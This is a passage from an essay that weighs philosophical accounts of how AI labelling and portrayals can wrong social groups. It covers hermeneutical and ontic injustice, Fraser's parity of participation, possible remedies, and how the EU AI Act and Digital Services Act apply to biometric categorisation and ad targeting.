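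This relief can have a drawback. *Representation versus emancipation in modelling interactive human kinds* (Marchionni and Godman, 2024) cites research showing that when people attribute psychiatric symptoms to the brain, they think patients have less control over them. A chatbot that blames a user's depression on her brain chemistry might free her from guilt but also convince her that nothing she does will help. Knowing that the chatbot changed her view of herself would not be enough to judge whether it wronged her.

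### Control over one's own identity

One complaint is that AI systems define people who should define themselves. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, describe an argument by Origgi and Ciranna that people can lose control over their online identities, and may face a crisis when these clash with how they see themselves. Engelmann and Susser similarly argue that a minority loses some of its power to define itself if a model portrays it using the symbols of a dominant culture.

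Nobody has full control over their identity. A man who considers himself generous cannot require his friends to agree. Parents and teachers influence how people see themselves every day, so such influence is not wrong in itself.

A narrower and more convincing complaint is that the company whose advertising system labelled Ngozi "male" wrongs her by leaving her no way to respond. This builds on the point by Lu and colleagues that people cannot change the categories a machine applies to them. A friend who misjudges Ngozi, by contrast, may change his mind when she objects. The company could give her a way to respond without giving her sole authority over every description of her.

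### Lacking the concepts for an experience

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "hermeneutical injustice" for a wrong that concerns people's ability to understand their own lives. COHUBICOL's *Automated hermeneutical injustice* quotes her definition: "having some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of hermeneutical marginalisation. People are marginalised in this sense if they cannot take an equal part in shaping their society's shared concepts.

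Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before there was a name for it. She could neither make sense of what had happened nor explain it to others. She began to understand it after talking to Lin Farley, who taught a seminar at Cornell University. Farley and her students had compared their own experiences of unwanted advances, and these discussions eventually led to the term "sexual harassment".

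Milano and Prunkl argue that personalised systems make such comparisons harder, because people cannot see what the systems show to others. They call this "epistemic fragmentation". A woman who sees advertisements only for low-paid jobs may not know whether everyone sees the same ones. It took a team of researchers, in a 2015 study that Milano and Prunkl cite, to discover that setting the gender on Google's advertising settings page to "female" led to fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs.

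One could object that these women already knew the concept of sex discrimination and lacked only evidence that it was happening to them. Milano and Prunkl reply that things can go wrong at three stages: nobody may have formed the concept, decision-makers may not have taken it up, or people may be unable to apply it to their own case. Fragmentation could cause any of these failures. But this reply broadens Fricker's idea considerably, since personalisation isolates rich men as well as poor women. Milano and Prunkl answer that this isolation hurts disadvantaged groups most because those groups suffer more algorithmic discrimination. This is plausible, but they make a conceptual argument and do not measure the difference.

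Their argument works best for the unnamed groups that recommender systems create. Members of such a group would have no word for what they have in common, and would have trouble finding one another to invent one.

The same technology can also give people concepts they lacked. Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of marginalised groups to find their peers, and that isolation is sometimes welcome because anonymity lets people explore new ideas safely. Some LGBTQ+ users said that TikTok helped them explore their identities. If a loop gave people a good description of an experience they had struggled to understand, it would reduce hermeneutical injustice even though it changed them.

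### Belonging to an unjust category

Jenkins (2016), in *Ontic Injustice*, argues that some social categories wrong people simply by including them. She compares this with a jury that, out of prejudice, thinks a Black defendant is lying. The jury wrongs the defendant even if no miscarriage of justice follows.

Jenkins's main example in a later book is marriage in a society whose law allows husbands to rape their wives. Being a wife there partly means being someone whose husband is legally allowed to do this. Jenkins thinks the law wrongs every wife, including one whose husband would never hurt her. She holds that a social category consists at least partly of "constraints and enablements", meaning what its members can and cannot do. Ontic injustice occurs when these conflict with what the members are morally entitled to.

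An AI label could create such a category if enough institutions acted on it. Suppose every large employer in a city uses the same hiring model, which rejects anyone it classifies as disabled. A disabled woman who loves her job may never apply for another, but on Jenkins's account the system still wrongs her, because being disabled in that city now means being someone employers will turn away. Ngozi's advertising label is a much weaker case, because it changes every week and restricts little beyond which advertisements she sees.

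Behrendt (2025) objects in *When and Why Is Social Kind Membership Morally Wrong?* that Jenkins provides no reliable way to identify unjust categories. To use her test, we must already know what people are entitled to, and theories of justice differ on this. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought people had very strong rights to their property, so on his theory "taxpayer" would be an unjust category. Entitlements also depend on categories. People are generally entitled to move about freely, but most of us think a state may imprison a convicted criminal. A defender of the old marriage laws could likewise claim that wives are entitled to less than other people.

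Jenkins offers several explanations of what makes ontic injustice wrong, and Behrendt finds exceptions to each. Jenkins says that an unjust category represents its members as having less moral worth, but Behrendt points out that a law conscripting only men can burden them unfairly without implying that they are worth less. Jenkins also says that such a category exposes people to a risk of harm. Being a firefighter does too without being unjust, though firefighters choose their risks.

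Behrendt would instead compare an existing category with a better version of it, and ask whether people could accept its purpose and rules on reflection. We could then call the old version of "wife" defective without rejecting marriage. But a looping effect makes this test harder to use. If years of stereotyped career advice have taught women to expect less, they may accept a role they would once have rejected, and their agreement would be partly a product of the loop we are using it to judge.

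Jenkins distinguishes three kinds of gender, according to a review of her 2023 book *Ontology and Oppression* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews: a position in a social hierarchy, the way people treat one another in particular settings, and a person's own identity. The first can be oppressive for women, while some versions of the other two are not. The reviewer doubts that Jenkins has explained why all three count as gender. The distinction is still useful for AI, because someone can object to how a hiring model treats women without objecting to a woman describing herself as one.

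### Losing equal standing

Engelmann and Susser argue that the wrong is misrecognition, a failure to treat people as having equal social standing. They draw on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argues that a just society allows all its adult members "to interact with one another as peers". This requires both that resources be distributed fairly and that institutions not persistently devalue some kinds of people. Fraser illustrates the second requirement with a Black banker on Wall Street who has plenty of money but can't get a taxi to stop for him.

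Fraser calls her standard "parity of participation" and uses it to test both a group's complaint and the remedy it proposes. The group must show that existing attitudes or institutions prevent its members from taking part in society as equals. The remedy must not subordinate anyone, inside or outside the group. White supremacists who say that living beside other races damages their self-esteem fail this test, because satisfying them would lower the standing of others. A religious minority also fails if it seeks recognition for practices that make its women unequal.

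By this standard, hardening a group is not always unjust. If a chatbot leads members of a group to cook more often and in more similar ways, the group has hardened, but its members may still deal with everyone else as equals. Injustice can also occur when a group's behavior stays the same, as when stories that portray disabled people as incapable lead employers to reject them. Flattering stereotypes can also do harm. If a model portrays everyone in a group as brilliant at mathematics, members who struggle with it may lose standing among their own peers.

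The theory explains better than the others why a stereotype can wrong people who never see it, but its standard doesn't tell a developer which portrayals are acceptable. Fraser says, and Engelmann and Susser agree, that no algorithm can calculate whether parity exists and that people must settle the question through public debate. But a chatbot has to answer its users before that debate ends, and its answers will follow somebody's judgement. People who lack equal standing may also have little influence over the debate.

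### May a model portray a group as it should be?

Engelmann and Susser argue that making a portrayal more accurate is not enough to correct a stereotype, because an accurate picture can help preserve an injustice. They cite research by Safiya Noble, who found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce at the time, but they also reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing more women as doctors than the statistics support, though they acknowledge that this could make a system less reliable and less trusted.

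Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about research on gender and race. Marchionni and Godman compare a "representational" approach, which aims to describe a group as accurately as possible, with an "emancipatory" approach, which aims to describe it in ways that help free it from injustice. Sally Haslanger, a leading defender of the emancipatory approach, defines women by their subordinate position in society and men by their privileged one. She wants these definitions to draw attention to the hierarchy so that people can fight it.

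The definitions could have the opposite effect. Jennifer Saul warns that a woman who comes to believe that women are subordinate by definition might feel powerless to change anything, and that men might feel more secure in their power. Theodor Bach argues more broadly that reformers need accurate knowledge of what holds a group's characteristics together before they can change them, so researchers should describe the group first and leave intervention to politics.

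Marchionni and Godman accept that reformers need accurate knowledge, but deny that only the representational approach can provide it. They make three main points:

- Values can guide which questions researchers ask without deciding the answers. One team treated divorce as an opportunity for personal growth as well as a loss, and still based its conclusions on evidence.
- Researchers who want to help a group have a reason to revise a description that turns out to harm it.
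- Descriptions that aim only at accuracy can change people too. If scientists report that women avoid risks because they have less testosterone, some women may become more cautious, and others may think the difference is inevitable.

The last point matters most for looping effects. The job board's prediction in the earlier example was accurate partly because its own advertising had helped produce the result. But Marchionni and Godman concede that, at an abstract level, their position may amount to aiming for accuracy while keeping political goals in view. They do not claim to have shown that emancipation should be the overriding goal.

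Whether an AI should match a group's real proportions depends largely on what the user has asked for. If she asks what share of engineers are women and the true figure is 15 per cent, an answer of 50 per cent would deceive her. It could also hurt the women it was meant to help, by hiding how few of them get these jobs. A story about an engineer is different, because a fictional character is not a claim about the workforce. If a model's stories matched the real figure, someone who read ten of them would have about a one in five chance (0.85 to the power of 10) of meeting no woman engineer. A developer can reasonably include more women in the stories while keeping the factual answer accurate.

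Image searches fall between these cases, since some people use them to find an illustration and others to learn who works in a profession. A search engine could show a varied set of doctors and state the actual proportions beside the images.

### Who speaks for a divided group?

Like "Hispanic", the label "autistic" has divided the people it describes. Hacking writes that some advocates object to "the autistic child" and prefer "children with autism", because they think the first turns people into specimens. But a parent who founded the Autism Society of America thought autism was "who my son is, not just a characteristic".

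It is unclear who should have a say in setting a group's categories. Parents often speak for autistic children, but the autistic adults who talked of a liberation front wanted to speak for themselves. Neither group necessarily represents autistic people who cannot speak or write. A company that consults "the autistic community" therefore takes a side when it chooses whom to invite.

Training methods can then erase whatever disagreement remains. Companies often ask people to choose between a chatbot's answers, then combine their choices into a single score that the model learns to maximise. Suppose 60 per cent of the people consulted prefer "autistic person" and 40 per cent prefer "person with autism". A model that always chooses the higher-scoring phrase will use "autistic person" every time. It could instead use both phrases in proportion to their support, or ask each user which they prefer.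 Engelmann and Susser point out that every method of handling disagreement favours some accounts of the group over others.

Fraser's test limits what a majority may decide. If most members of a religious group want a chatbot to say that women in the group should obey their husbands, being a majority does not entitle them to the chatbot's endorsement. The chatbot can still report that many members hold this view and that others disagree.

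### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to stop sorting people by identity. A ticket machine that charged everyone the same price would not need to guess anyone's gender. But removing a category from the records can hide discrimination without ending it. Milano and Prunkl describe an American healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. It measured illness by a patient's healthcare costs over a year, and Black patients had used less healthcare because they had less access to it. Scientists found the error by comparing patients by race. Without race in the records, the algorithm would have made the same mistake, and scientists could not have made that comparison.

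A company can reduce this problem by keeping identity data for audits and barring its other systems from using that data. The company would still have to collect and protect sensitive information that could harm people if it leaked.

Letting people describe themselves would correct many wrong labels and respect their own view of who they are. This works when someone fills in an account, but not when a camera photographs strangers. Self-description may also give companies more information to exploit. Lu and colleagues, who favour more flexible descriptions of identity, question whether people would benefit if machines understood them better, given that companies profit from such knowledge. They stress that a more flexible description need not be more detailed. An app could let a user leave her gender blank, or change it without storing every earlier answer.

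Companies could also show users what their systems have inferred. Milano and Prunkl identify three obstacles: people may not know that a profile exists, be able to see it, or be able to understand it. Even from a clear profile, a user can't learn how the system treats others. Ngozi would learn more from a notice that a job advertisement had reached 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women than from her own label. Publishing group figures like these would help people compare their experiences. However, figures for very small groups could expose individuals, and showing people their own labels could start a new loop.

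More varied portrayals would address hardening directly, because they give readers more than one way to imagine a member of the group. But it is hard to decide how much variety to include and of what kind. Fraser thinks institutions can wrong people by exaggerating their differences or by ignoring what is distinctive about them. A model that gave deaf characters the same lives as hearing ones would avoid stereotypes, but it might never mention sign language.

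The last option is to involve members of the group in designing the system. They may notice errors that outsiders would miss, and can challenge choices that developers present as neutral. But the company usually decides who takes part, what they may discuss and whether their advice changes the model. Participation can also reshape the group it is meant to protect. Engelmann and Susser warn that powerful members may determine the approved portrayal, and that others may then feel pressure to conform to it. If the group's representatives endorse one description and a chatbot repeats it to millions of people, members could find it harder to depart from that description.

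None of these remedies is enough alone, but some can make up for the weaknesses of others. Self-description would let people correct a label, and protected audit data would show whether the system still treated groups unequally. Participants could produce several portrayals instead of having to agree on one. These measures would also give people a way to respond, which Ngozi lacked.

### What EU law covers

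Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, age or disability. The ban has applied since February 2025. It does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and it makes an exception for some police work.

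The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Gender is again missing from the list. Platforms also may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know are children. The largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, but users have to choose it.

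The table applies the two main restrictions to examples from earlier sections and some similar cases. Other laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment, may also apply.

| Case | AI Act's biometric ban | Limit on sensitive data in advertising |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's camera guesses customers' sexual orientation from their faces | Prohibits it | Does not apply |
| A ticket machine labels Ngozi "female" from her face | Does not prohibit it | Does not apply |
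| A platform targets an advertisement at users it has profiled as Muslim | Does not apply if it used only their browsing | Prohibits it |
| A platform shows Ngozi power tools because it has labelled her "male" | Does not apply | Does not prohibit it |
| A chatbot gives Ngozi the iron advice meant for men | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A company trains a model on stories that link non-binary people to the arts | Does not apply | Does not apply |

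From August 2026, the AI Act is also due to require operators to tell people when a biometric categorisation system is in use. Passengers would know that the ticket machine was classifying them, but the operator would not have to tell them which label they had received.

Both restrictions act on the first link of the loop by preventing some labels or some uses of them. They do not limit how a chatbot portrays a group, or address what happens when people change their behaviour and a later model learns from it. Another part of the AI Act comes closer to addressing this feedback. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release, such as some hiring tools, to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Most high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some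 cases until December 2027. An ordinary chatbot that writes stories or gives career advice is not automatically a high-risk system, so this requirement would not usually cover the portrayals that reach the most people.
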